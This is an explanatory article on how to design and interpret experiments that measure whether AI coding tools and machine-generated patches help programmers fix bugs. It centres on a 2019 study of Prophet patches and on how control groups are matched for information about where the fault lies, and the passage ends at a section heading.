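# Comparing programmers with and without an AI coding tool: interface effects, pre-generated outputs and matched information

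## What differs between a programmer who has an AI coding tool and one who does not?

An AI coding tool is a program that writes, changes or reviews code for a programmer. Some tools finish a line as the programmer types it, some answer questions in a chat window, and agents edit files and run tests on their own. To find out whether such a tool helps, researchers usually give it to some programmers but not others and compare the two groups' results. The comparison produces a single difference, such as twenty minutes saved on a task, which has several possible causes. The programmers may have benefited from the code the tool wrote, from the way the tool displayed it, or from a fact the code revealed, such as which line of the program was at fault.

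### How an experiment with programmers works

In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one thing, keeps the rest the same, and looks for a change in some outcome. *A practical guide to controlled experiments of software engineering tools* (Ko, LaToza and Burnett, 2013) describes the usual form for programming tools. The researcher randomly assigns people to one of two groups or conditions, called arms. The control arm uses a baseline tool and the treatment arm uses the new one, with the same instructions, tasks and surroundings. Random assignment spreads skill and experience over both arms by chance, so a difference in the outcome too large for chance to explain must come from the tool.

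Peng and colleagues ran an early trial of this kind with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside the editor. According to the summary in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), their 95 programmers wrote a web server in 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. The measured effect of a tool depends on what the control group has instead, which varies between studies. Vaithilingam and colleagues compared Copilot with Intellisense, an ordinary autocomplete feature, and Imai compared it with human pair programming.

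Peng's design is between-subjects, in which each person works in only one arm. Programmers differ a great deal in speed, and with few participants those differences can hide the effect of a tool. In a within-subjects design, each person works under both conditions, on different tasks, and so serves as their own comparison. But the order of the conditions then matters, because by the second task people have had practice, are tired, or have learned a technique from the tool. Researchers counterbalance by varying who gets the tool first and on which task, so that these influences affect both conditions equally.

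Counterbalancing assumes that carryover from the first condition to the second is symmetric and so cancels out on average, as *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) states formally. This is doubtful with coding tools, because someone who has just watched a tool solve a problem may use the technique in the next task, while someone who has just worked alone has nothing equivalent to take along. Drug trials deal with carryover by waiting until the first drug has left the body, but programmers cannot unlearn, as Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*. They reviewed 67 experiments, all from papers that cited guidelines on modelling carryover, and found that researchers included it in the statistical model only about 3% of the time. When the treatment is a fact about a particular bug, carryover is unavoidable,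 because nobody can fix the same bug afresh after learning where it is.

According to Ko and colleagues, evaluations of programming tools most often measure whether participants succeed at the task, how long they take, and how useful they think the tool is. Success and time should be considered together, because people can work faster by taking less care. Participants' opinion of the tool is the weakest of the three measures. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell and colleagues in which participants were 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had designed it, even when it was worse.

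Programmers can believe that an AI tool sped them up when it slowed them down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 real tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that they took 19% longer with it, but afterwards estimated that it had saved them 20%. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found that 71.1% of the productivity results based on perception were positive, against 54.5% of those based on objective measures. The two sets of results come partly from different studies, so misjudgement may not explain the whole gap.

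### Patches that pass the tests

Bug fixing is the easiest setting for seeing what a tool provides, and research on it began well before language models. In automated program repair, a system receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation* (2026) describes three phases: the system locates suspicious code, generates candidate changes, and runs the tests on each candidate, discarding those that fail. Researchers call a patch that passes "plausible". It may still be wrong, because tests check only some of what a program has to do. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the output of GenProg, an early repair system whose developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. They found plausible patches for 18 of the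 bugs and correct ones for 2.

Later systems do far better, but some of their plausible patches are still incorrect. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues checked plausible patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, and found that 7.8% were incorrect on average. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) see the same problem in coding agents, which write tests and revise their code in response to the results. The paper treats plausibility as relative to a set of tests, so a patch can be plausible under one set and fail a broader one. A programmer who receives a machine-made patch therefore has to judge whether it is correct, and an experiment that gives programmers such patches measures their judgment as well as the code.

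### Four things in one package

Random assignment accounts for differences between people, but it can't separate the effects of the tool's parts. Everyone in the treatment arm receives the tool's code, display, hints and prompt box together, so a larger sample doesn't help. Published discussion of confounds (differences between groups, other than the one under study, that could explain the result) tends to concern the people and the tasks. Wittig and colleagues found a median of one confounding variable discussed per paper among the 27 papers in their review that explicitly studied productivity. The most common were developers' experience, their experience with AI tools, and the complexity of the task.

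The package has at least four components. One is side information, meaning facts that an output reveals besides the code it proposes. A programmer who sees a patch to line 212 learns that the bug is probably at or near that line, which can be useful even when the patch is bad. Qi and colleagues built a repair system, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for just 3 bugs, but its plausible patches often pointed to exactly the lines that needed changing. Side information can also explain success in industry. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, note that repair tools at Facebook can get fixes into production sooner, but that this may simply be because the tools drew developers' attention to those defects.

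A programmer with the tool also sees the content of the proposed code, which can have a negative effect. Eladawy and colleagues gave 40 student developers real bugs to fix, sometimes with a suggestion. When the suggestion was correct, 93.3% repaired the bug. When the suggestion was wrong but passed the project's tests, 67.5% handed in a patch that also passed the tests but didn't make the program do what it should.

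The interface covers how a programmer requests output, sees it, compares it with the existing code and inserts it. It could matter a good deal, because programmers spend much of their time reading suggestions. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* describes an observation of 21 programmers who spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions and 14% writing code. The last component is the freedom to prompt, which only a live tool (one that responds during the session) offers. The programmer decides when to ask, what to ask and whether to ask again, and so can choose between small and large suggestions. Barke and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that programmers want small suggestions they can check quickly when they know what to do next, and larger ones as starting points when they work with unfamiliar code.

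### Adding the components one at a time

Imagine five groups of programmers, each with one thing more than the group before, and write Y for the share of a group that fixes a bug correctly. Y₀ belongs to programmers with only the bug report and their usual editor. Y₁ adds the location of the fault. Y₂ adds a proposed patch in a plain text file, Y₃ puts the same patch into the tool's own interface, and Y₄ is the live tool with free prompting. The total difference is then a sum of steps:

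Y₄ − Y₀ = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁) + (Y₃ − Y₂) + (Y₄ − Y₃)

The steps are, in order, the effects of side information, content, interface and prompting. The equation holds for any values because the middle terms cancel.

In an invented example, an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but its checkout program charges some customers who qualify. The bug is a single condition, in several thousand lines of code, that checks the order total after discounts instead of before. Given half an hour, 40% of programmers fix it without the AI coding tool and 70% fix it with the tool. The table gives four possible explanations for the difference.

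| What the programmers have | Mostly side information | Mostly content | Mostly interface | Mostly prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only (Y₀) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| + faulty line (Y₁) | 66% | 44% | 43% | 42% |
| + patch as plain text (Y₂) | 68% | 66% | 46% | 45% |
| + the tool's interface (Y₃) | 69% | 68% | 67% | 48% |
| + free prompting (Y₄) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If side information explains the thirty-point gap, people without the tool fail because they cannot find the condition in time, and anyone who is shown the line sees the mistake. A much simpler tool that only highlighted suspicious lines would then do nearly as well. If content explains it, people find the line easily enough but change the wrong thing, and the patch shows them which total to use. If the interface explains it, programmers given the same patch in a text file misread it or never compare it with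 the original, while the tool shows old and new code side by side. If prompting explains it, programmers distrust a ready-made patch until they can ask why the discount matters. An experiment with only the first and last rows would find the same gap in every case, and adding participants would make the estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right.

The size of a step also depends on what came before it. Suppose, in a new example, that 50% of programmers succeed with a plain-text patch. Adding the better interface raises this to 66%, and then adding prompting raises it to 70%, so the interface seems to add 16 points and prompting 4. If prompting is added first, through a bare text window, success rises to 65%, and the interface adds only the last 5 points. The total gain is 20 points in either order, but the split changes because both components address the same problem,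 that the programmer does not understand the patch, and whichever is added first accounts for most of the gain. Components can also depend on each other. For example, a viewer for comparing alternative patches is useless until the programmer can ask for alternatives.

Some orders are impossible because a patch normally shows which line it changes, so a programmer cannot see the content before learning the location. Code also has to be presented through some interface, and the plain text file in Y₂ is one choice of interface. A figure for "the effect of the content" therefore means little unless the baseline is reported with it.

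### Two questions that need different control groups

An estimand is the exact quantity an experimenter wants to estimate. Two are reasonable here. One is the value of the tool as shipped, Y₄ − Y₀, which compares the whole package with ordinary work. The other is the value of the tool's output, Y₂ − Y₁, which is what the proposed code adds for someone who already has the side information and sees the code in a neutral format.

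Medicine has a similar pair of comparisons. In 1967 the statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch distinguished pragmatic trials, which help doctors choose between treatments, from explanatory trials, which test how a treatment works. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, in the James Lind Library, retells their example of a cancer treatment in which thirty days of chemotherapy prepare the patient for radiotherapy. To learn whether the chemotherapy makes radiotherapy work better, researchers must also delay the control patients' radiotherapy until day 31, so that only the chemotherapy differs. To learn which treatment to prescribe, they should start the control patients' radiotherapy at once, as doctors would in practice. Telling control programmers which line is faulty serves the same purpose as the thirty-day wait. Programmers rarely have this information in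 ordinary work, but the explanatory comparison requires it.

Whether the interface counts as a confound depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. A company deciding whether to buy the tool will get the interface along with the code, so the interface is part of the treatment, and removing it would change the question. A researcher who wants to know whether the generated code helps has to separate the code's effect from the interface's, because a good display could make useless patches look helpful and a clumsy one could hide the value of good patches. Ko and colleagues distinguish useful tools from usable ones and warn of the second risk, since participants in a short session may never reach the useful part of a tool that is hard to operate. For this reason, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, generated their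 patches before the sessions began.

The tool and the code it writes can differ greatly in value. In the first column of the table, the tool is worth thirty points to its buyer, while the code it writes is worth two.

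## How did a 2019 study separate machine-generated patches from the tool that made them?

To measure the value of generated patches apart from the tool, Cambronero and colleagues gave six programmers five machine-generated patches for each of two bugs, and told six others which line was faulty. Neither group ran the repair tool. In the notation above, this comparison estimates Y₂ − Y₁, the effect of the patches' content. The programmers who had the patches did not produce more correct fixes and were no faster, although the researchers had expected the patches to help.

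The twelve participants came from the doctoral programme in computer science at MIT. Each had programmed for at least four years and had at least one year's recent experience of C or C++. The researchers asked them about 42 concepts in C. Eight felt confident writing at least 25 of them and were classed as experts. After random assignment, each arm had four experts and two non-experts. Eight people worked for 80 minutes, 40 for each bug. The other four had 45 minutes, so that the researchers could see how people use patches under time pressure. All four non-experts happened to be in the long sessions, so differences between long and short sessions may reflect skill as well as time.

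The patches came from Prophet, a repair system for C programs described in Long and Rinard's *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*. Repair systems usually locate, change and test code. Prophet also ranks the candidate changes with a statistical model of successful human patches, and tests them in that order. Martin Rinard worked on both Prophet and the 2019 study, so bias against the tool is unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

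### Keeping everything else equal

The researchers ran Prophet before the sessions and handed out the patches as source files, with a comment marking the generated code. They did this "to control for the possible effect of the tool's interface". Participants did not have to learn Prophet's commands or wait for its output. When Prophet found any plausible patch, it took 108.9 minutes on average to find the first one, which is longer than the longest session. Generating the patches in advance also meant that everyone in the treated group judged the same five patches.

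This removed Prophet's ranking as well as its interface, because Cambronero and colleagues put their five patches in random order. Long and Rinard report that Prophet ranked a correct patch first among 21 plausible patches for one bug and first among 1,423 for the other, so someone who ran Prophet and accepted its top suggestion would have fixed both bugs. The experiment therefore tests how well people can use a small, unranked set of patches, rather than the value of Prophet.

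The proportion of correct patches, one in five, was also a design choice. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), Long and Rinard found that plausible patches typically outnumber correct ones by tens to one in PHP, and by hundreds or even a thousand to one in other programs. Finding one correct patch among five is much easier than finding one at those ratios, though harder than accepting whichever patch Prophet ranked first.

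To match the side information, the researchers told the control group the exact faulty line. This works only when all the patches change the same line. If the five patches had changed three different lines, the treated group would have had three possible locations for the bug, while the control group would have known the right one. So the researchers looked for bugs with at least five plausible patches, one of them correct, all on the line that the project's own developers had changed. The bugs also had to require some understanding of the application and be fixable without special tools such as memory checkers. Two bugs met these conditions. In an earlier experiment, *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao and colleagues had told the control group only which method was faulty.

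Several smaller precautions dealt with other ways in which the arms could have come to differ:

- Each arm had its own written instructions and tutorial video, so that neither learned what the other had received. Everyone practised on a trial task before the clock started.
- The two arms never shared a room. The researchers also told people that setups varied, so that nobody would feel hurried when someone else left early.
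- Everyone worked in the same preconfigured virtual machine, with the faulty file and a description of the bug in the top folder. Nobody lost time setting up a compiler or hunting for the right file.
- Participants could not add debugging tools of their own, because someone who already knew a good debugger would have had an advantage unrelated to the patches.

The virtual machine also recorded the screen. Two researchers independently took notes on about nine hours of recordings, then agreed on categories of behaviour and measured how often each occurred. They published the recordings, the virtual machines and the instructions so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

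### The two bugs

One bug was in libtiff, a library for reading TIFF images, which store a picture in strips. When an uncompressed image had more than one strip and the first two differed in size, the library treated the recorded sizes as wrong, issued a warning and re-estimated them. But the last strip can be shorter than the rest, so a valid two-strip image could fail this check. The developers fixed the bug by changing the strip-count condition from "more than 1" to "more than 2".

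The other bug was in PHP's `substr_compare`, which compares part of one string with another string, up to a maximum number of characters. The faulty code first reduced that maximum (`len`) to the number of characters left in the first string:

```c
if (len > s1_len - offset) {
    len = s1_len - offset;
}
```

A call in PHP's own tests, which Debian's *substr_compare.phpt* preserves, shows why this is wrong. It compares "abcde" with "abcdef" over at most ten characters, and the answer should be −1 because the first string is shorter. The faulty code cuts the ten to five, compares "abcde" with the first five letters of "abcdef", and returns 0, which means that the strings are equal. The developers fixed the bug by deleting the three lines. Prophet's correct patch disables them, by adding a condition that is never true. One of its wrong patches looks very similar:

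```c
/* correct */
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(1)) {

/* plausible but wrong */
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !((ht == 4))) {
```

According to *PHP at the Core*, a guide to PHP's internals, `ht` is the number of arguments in the call. The test call above has four arguments, so the wrong patch skips the faulty step and returns −1, as it should. But `substr_compare` also accepts a fifth argument, which makes it ignore capitalization. With that argument, `ht` is 5, so the faulty step runs and the bug reappears. Debian's test file has only one five-argument call that returns a result, and it compares two characters, too few to trigger the faulty step. Both patches therefore give the same test results. To tell them apart, a programmer has to find out what `ht` means, and the recordings show one participant searching the whole file for it.

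### What the programmers did with the patches

The two groups submitted roughly the same number of correct fixes and took about the same time to submit their first one. The treated group made twelve submissions. Seven were unchanged supplied patches, one was a supplied patch with a different comparison operator, and four, all from the long sessions, were the participants' own code. Most people who submitted a supplied patch chose a wrong one.

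Later papers have described this result loosely. Participants adopted supplied patches in more than half of their submissions but struggled to choose the right one, yet *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) summarises the result as showing that patches alone are not enough to get developers to integrate them. In *Show Me Why It's Correct*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the control group as people who fixed the bug manually without patches, but omit that these people knew the exact line. A reader could conclude that patches are no better than ordinary debugging, a comparison the experiment did not make.

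Participants given patches spent an average of 21% of the time allotted to each bug looking at them, or about eight minutes of a 40-minute slot. They spent another 7.5% searching the code for variables that appeared in the patches, and the rest on the original code, the tests and the background notes. Cambronero and colleagues had expected people to rely more on the patches because the code was unfamiliar. They suggest that participants may have wanted to understand the program before accepting a repair they could not explain. Individuals varied a lot, and one participant spent 52% of their time on the libtiff bug inspecting patches.

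Cambronero and colleagues also report that people neglected patches that made large changes, but the evidence is weak. For each bug, they measured the time spent on one patch that switched off the whole branch (the `if` statement and the code it controls). It averaged 3.1% of the allotted time. For the PHP bug this was the correct patch, so anyone who skipped it missed the right fix. Participants spent 21% of the allotted time on all five patches together, so an equal split would have given each patch 4.2%. The shortfall is only about one percentage point, with a standard deviation of 2.6 and six people.

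If the programmers did avoid patches that deleted code, they had good reason. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of 110 plausible patches from GenProg were equivalent to deleting functionality, and that nearly all of its plausible patches were wrong. The PHP bug was one of the few in their benchmark where deleting code was correct. Deletion was wrong for the libtiff bug because it removes a check that other images need. A programmer who generally distrusted deletion would have been right far more often than wrong, but would have failed to fix the PHP bug.

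### How much twelve people can show

With so few participants, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small groups. It gives the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups had the same true success rate. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

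With twelve submissions in each arm, 2 correct fixes against 8 gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is just significant, but 3 against 8 gives about 0.10. The treated group could therefore have produced more than twice as many correct fixes as the control group without a significant result. If the true success rates were 40% without patches and 70% with them, the same gap as in the online-shop example, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five.

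Even that is optimistic, because it treats the submissions as independent. Each person worked on both bugs, and someone who reads C well is more likely to get both right. In the extreme case, where everyone gets both right or both wrong, each arm has only six independent results, and one success against five gives a p-value of about 0.08. The data make a very large benefit unlikely but are compatible with either a moderate benefit or moderate harm.

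The patches may also have had strong but opposite effects that cancelled out. In a later experiment by Eladawy and colleagues, correct suggestions helped developers and plausible but wrong ones misled them. The treated participants in 2019 had one correct patch and four plausible but wrong ones for each bug. Some may have succeeded because they saw the correct patch, while others submitted a wrong patch when they would have written a better one themselves. The average would then show no change. The effect sizes from the later experiment can't be applied directly to the 2019 study, because Eladawy and colleagues' comparison group had only the project's tests and did not know the faulty line.

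A separate problem is that the researchers shuffled the patches once and then showed everyone the same order, with the correct patch second for libtiff and third for PHP. If many people chose a particular wrong patch, it may have been because its code looked convincing or because it came early in the list. Position can't explain everything, since the branch-removing libtiff patch came first in its list but received little attention. The researchers could easily have separated the two explanations by varying the order between participants. Five orders are enough to put every patch in every position once.

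Cambronero and colleagues discuss further limits. Participants had never seen the code that contained the two bugs, and someone who knew the project might recognise the correct patch more easily. They argue that this is still realistic, because new employees and outside contractors often repair unfamiliar code. They also reminded the treated group that patches might be wrong, and did not reveal that each set contained a correct one. They had hoped this would encourage people to try more patches, but it may have had the opposite effect. Finally, the control group knew exactly where the fault was. Real fault-finding tools are often less exact, so patches might have shown more benefit if the control group had relied on one.

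### Were plain files a control or a handicap?

The treated participants had no tool for comparing patches. Some put two files side by side, and others switched back and forth between them, most often when the patches were nearly identical. Many patches differed only in a single condition. Cambronero and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a comparison tool may have made the patches harder to understand.

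Both arms worked under the same restriction, but it mattered much more to the treated group because the control group had nothing to compare. The ban on extra debugging tools also affected the treated group more. A control participant had to work out what one line should do, while a treated participant who wanted to use the patches had to work out how five versions of that line would behave, which is much easier when one can stop the program and look at its variables.

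Wang and colleagues had 28 participants each repair three Java bugs, using patches that a repair system had generated beforehand and inspecting them in a different way for each bug. When participants read through the list by hand, 20 of the 28 chose a correct patch. With InPaFer, a patch filter that Liang, Lou and colleagues (2020) presented in *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, 26 did. With a new tool that showed the program's variables under each patch side by side, all 28 did, and they took 7.5 minutes on average, compared with 11.75 by hand. The candidate patches for each bug were the same in all three conditions, so the results provide some evidence that an experiment that shows patches only as plain files can understate how useful they are.

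But most of Wang and colleagues' participants succeeded even without special tools, from lists that could be much longer than five (one bug had 33 plausible patches). So the lack of a comparison tool is probably not the only reason people chose badly in 2019. Wang and colleagues' participants may also have done better than those in 2019 because they could use an ordinary debugger and were asked to identify the correct patch, which implied that there was one.

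Cambronero and colleagues asked whether bare patches help someone who already knows the faulty line, and plain files were a legitimate control for that question. But plain files were a handicap for the broader question of whether machine-generated patches can help programmers, because a practical repair tool could include a comparison view. Wang and colleagues did not settle the broader question either. All their participants had patches, so their experiment cannot show whether patches in a good viewer help more than knowing the faulty line.

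## What should the control group be told?

The control group in the 2019 study knew exactly which line was faulty. Other researchers have told their control groups less, and this choice determines what the comparison measures.

Besides the location of the bug, a reader learns from a patch that a change in one place may be enough, and what sort of mistake to look for, such as a wrong condition or a missing check. Researchers who match the side information usually match only the location, and they do so more or less precisely:

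| What the control group has | What the difference between the groups estimates |
|---|---|
| The bug report only | The value of the patch and everything it gives away |
| The bug report and failing tests | The same, minus whatever the tests already show about where the program fails |
| The name of the faulty method | The value of the proposed code, plus help with finding the right line inside the method |
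| The exact faulty line | The value of the proposed code to someone who already knows where the bug is |

If the patches come as plain files, the top row gives Y₂ − Y₀ in the earlier notation and the bottom row gives Y₂ − Y₁. The middle rows usually fall somewhere in between, depending on the program. Knowing the name of the faulty method nearly identifies the faulty line if the method has five lines, but not if it has 300. A failing test may print a stack trace, which lists the calls in progress when the program crashed and can lead straight to the fault, or it may report only that the answer was 4 instead of 5.

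### When the control group knows the method

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao and colleagues asked 95 people to fix five real bugs in Java programs. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each bug, a participant received a high-quality machine-generated patch, a low-quality one, or just the name of the faulty method. All the patches passed the tests. The quality labels came from an earlier survey in which 85 developers and students ranked the patches by acceptability, so a "high-quality" patch was not necessarily correct. Tao and colleagues gave the control group the method's name "for fair comparison", because the patches revealed the bug's location. They added that developers often know the rough area, for example from a detailed bug report.

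Participants submitted 337 patches. In the control group, 52 of 109 were correct (48%), compared with 82 of 116 (71%) for people given high-quality patches and 37 of 112 (33%) for people given low-quality ones.

The odds of success, the number of successes divided by the number of failures, were 52/57, or 0.91, in the control group and 82/34, or 2.41, with a high-quality patch. The odds ratio, the second figure divided by the first, is 2.6, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 1.5 to 4.6. For low-quality patches the odds ratio is 0.54, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.93. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat several submissions by one person as independent.

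Tao and colleagues also fitted a regression, a statistical model that in effect compares similar people working on the same bug. It gives an odds ratio of 3.5 for high-quality patches and 0.58 for low-quality ones, though the second is no longer significant (p = 0.09). Pooling easy and hard bugs pulls an odds ratio towards 1, so the ratio could rise from 2.6 to 3.5 even if the simple comparison was unbiased. Suppose that without a patch 80% of people fix an easy bug and 20% fix a hard one. If a patch multiplies the odds of fixing either bug by 3.5, those rates rise to 93% and 47%. The average rate rises from 50% to 70%, an odds ratio of only 2.3. The regression may also include fewer people, because it uses years of Java experience, which only 72 of the 95 participants reported.

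People with low-quality patches did worse than people who had only the name of the buggy method. A control group with less information might have hidden this harm, because even a bad patch shows roughly where the bug is, and that advantage could have offset the damage done by the bad code.

Giving the control group the method name did not fully match the location information in a high-quality patch, which also showed the exact line to change. In the bug that participants found hardest, the program crashed on one line, but the repair, a missing `if`, belonged five lines above it, so anyone who started from the crash was looking at the wrong line. With the high-quality patch, 70% of submissions were correct, while nobody in the other two groups fixed the bug. The patch supplied both the right line and the right condition, so it's impossible to tell which of them the control group needed. For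 the easiest bug, which needed only a common kind of check for a missing value, the control group did better than either group with patches.

The percentages are based on submitted patches, and participants could skip bugs. The graduate students, who worked in supervised sessions, submitted 216 of a possible 220 patches. The engineers and crowd workers, who worked online, submitted 121 of 255. If being given a patch made people online more willing to try a hard bug, their submissions are not comparable across groups. But the three conditions ranked in the same order among the students, who skipped almost nothing, so skipping can't explain the whole pattern.

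### When the control group has only the tests

Eladawy and colleagues had 40 developers work on four bugs each, in 160 sessions of about half an hour. Each developer worked on one bug as a control, with only the code and the project's tests. For the other three, they were given a different kind of suggestion each time: the fix written by the project's developers, a correct machine-generated patch, and a plausible but wrong patch, which the researchers call "deceptive".

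Without a suggestion, 15 of 40 attempts produced a correct fix. With a correct machine-generated patch 44 of 45 did, and with a deceptive one 8 of 40. (The denominators are uneven because for one bug the machine's patch was identical to the developers' fix, so the researchers counted those sessions under both headings.)

Eladawy and colleagues report that a correct patch increased debugging success by 14,000% and that a deceptive one reduced it by 65%. Both figures are changes in the odds of success, estimated by regression. Correct patches raised the success rate from 38% to 98%, or 2.6 times as high, and deceptive ones lowered it to 20%, or about half.

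The paper doesn't report confidence intervals, but its coefficients and p-values imply them. A correct patch multiplied the odds of success by about 140, with an interval from roughly 10 to 1,850. A deceptive patch multiplied them by 0.35, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.14, so the data are just compatible with no harm. The interval for correct patches is so wide because only one attempt with a correct machine-generated patch failed. In the raw counts, a second failure would have cut the odds ratio from 73 to 36, but the success rate only from 98% to 96%. The benefit is certainly large, but 14,000% describes it poorly because one more failure would change that figure so much.

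Some of the effect may have come from showing participants where the bug was. According to the paper, the failing tests "quickly led the participants to the relevant method", so in practice the control group knew nearly as much as the one in Tao's experiment, but it still had to find the faulty line. In the exit survey, 42.5% of participants said that the suggestions had helped them locate the bugs but not directly fix them.

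We can roughly estimate from the counts how large the share might be. Of the 25 attempts that failed without a suggestion, 15 ended with no patch and 10 with a wrong one. If the people who wrote the wrong patches had already found the right place, and everyone who submitted nothing would have succeeded if shown the line, success without a suggestion would have been 30 of 40, or 75%. Location would then account for about 37 of the 60 percentage points gained. The true share could be higher, because some of the ten may have edited the wrong place. It's more likely to be lower, because people who submit nothing after half an hour probably lack more than a line number. The experiment can't rule out a share of zero.

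The deceptive patches presumably revealed the general location too, yet people did worse with them. We can't tell from this whether the location was of little use to someone who had the tests, or whether it helped but the wrong code did more harm.

### Does location help on its own?

Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), told programmers where a bug might be without proposing any code. Their tool compared the statements that ran in failing tests with those that ran in passing ones, and listed the program's statements from most to least suspicious. Clicking on an entry opened that line in the editor. The participants, 34 graduate students, debugged a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines and an XML library of about 4,400.

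In the main experiment, 24 of the participants used the list for one program and ordinary debugging for the other. On Tetris they averaged 12.7 minutes with the list and 14.2 without it, and on the XML library they averaged 20.3 with it and 22.5 without. Neither difference was significant. Among the ten people who finished both tasks, those who had the list for Tetris were significantly faster on it than those who didn't (8.9 minutes against 14.5). But this is weak evidence that the list helps experts, because Parnin and Orso chose these ten by their performance in the experiment itself, where each had used the list for one task.

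With the other ten participants, they tested whether a more accurate list would help more. They gave five of them lists with the faulty Tetris statement moved down from position 7 to position 35, and the faulty XML statement moved up from position 83 to position 16. Neither change had a significant effect, though with only five people in each group, the test could have detected only an enormous one. Four of the five people with the worse Tetris list needed only a rough location, which they got by visiting a different statement, now in position 3, in the same function as the bug.

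The logs also suggest that people can look at a faulty line and learn little from it. Of ten people who clicked on the faulty statement, only one stopped using the tool at that point. The others continued for another ten minutes on average. Nobody had told them that the line was faulty, and it was one entry in a long list of suspects, so this result doesn't measure how useful it is to know where the fault is. A control group told the exact line would know the location for certain, which no one in this experiment did, and could spend all its time working out what is wrong there.

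The list may have led to better fixes, which completion times don't measure. Several people who debugged Tetris without it stopped the faulty behavior by changing the rotation code, but left the wrong setting that had caused it. Nobody who used the list to fix the fault did this. Information about a fault's location may also help people less when they already have some. Parnin and Orso suggest this as a reason why the list seemed to help only with Tetris, since the XML bug came with a stack trace and the Tetris bug didn't.

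Few experiments include both people with no help and people given only the bug's location. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, included both. Their 20 students, in five groups of four, each tried to fix the same eight Java bugs. One group worked unaided. Another had a ranked list of suspicious code, from a formula that repair tools commonly use to decide where to try changes. The other three groups had reports from three different repair tools.

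The unaided group produced 17 correct fixes in 32 tasks and the location group produced 16. Success depended on what the tools' reports contained. When a report contained a correct patch, 28 of 31 submissions were correct, compared with 23% when it contained only incorrect patches. Some reports had no patch because the tool had failed, and gave only a log of suspicious lines and unsuccessful attempts. People with these logs got 11 of 15 submissions right, close to the location group's 16 of 23.

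These results suggest that being told an imprecise location adds little for someone who can run the tests, and that a patch helps or harms mainly through its code. But Zhang and colleagues had only four people in a group, so they could easily have missed a useful benefit. None of these experiments compared unaided people with people who knew the exact line, so none measured Y₁ − Y₀ for the kind of control group used in 2019.

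### Is a control group that knows the line too strong?

Programmers seldom start work knowing exactly which line is faulty, and a typical fault-finding tool wouldn't identify it for them, since the faulty statements were in positions 7 and 83 on Parnin and Orso's list. If finding the fault is most of the job, as in one version of the online-shop example, a researcher who reveals the line has done most of the control group's work. The rest may be too easy for a patch to make any difference.

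The objection is a good one for deciding whether to buy the tool, but not for deciding whether the generated code helps. If people who are told only which line to change do as well as people who are given the patch, a tool that only highlights lines is the safer choice, because nobody can accept a wrong patch from it. Researchers can find this out only if they give some participants the location without the generated code.

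A more serious difficulty is that for some bugs, knowing the exact line gives the programmer most of the fix. When the fault is a missing piece of code, as in the hardest bug in Tao's experiment, there is no faulty line, so the researcher has to say where the missing code belongs. That tells the control group that something is missing. One of the bugs that Eladawy and colleagues used was a missing `return` in a switch statement (a list of alternative cases), and a programmer who knew where it belonged would hardly need a patch. In another, the code passed the wrong variable to a function, and knowing the line doesn't reveal which variable is right. Exact-line matching works well for bugs like the wrong variable, but for missing code it reveals part of the fix along with the location, and so understates what the patch adds.

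Language models have made it much easier to find the exact line containing a fault. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in 144 short Python programs and asked agents based on three models (Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8) to name the faulty line. With only the source code and a description of what the program should do, the agents were right 98.2% to 99.9% of the time. Because the models might have remembered the original programs from training, the researchers also rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, and accuracy was still 96.7% to 99.9%.

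On small programs, almost any output from a current assistant about a bug will reveal the right location. Comparing its users with unaided programmers therefore makes it harder to separate the effect of knowing the location from the effect of the output's other content than it was with older repair tools. But a control group that knows the exact line has also become more realistic, because a programmer could ask an assistant for the line and write the fix alone. Both points may fail on large projects, because the original programs had a median of 8 to 19 lines, depending on difficulty, and the agents knew that each contained exactly one bug.

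Daxerer and colleagues point out that the same confound affects studies that test agents without human participants. Most of these studies measure whether the agent repairs the program, which mixes its skill at finding faults with its skill at writing patches.

### What the assistant can see

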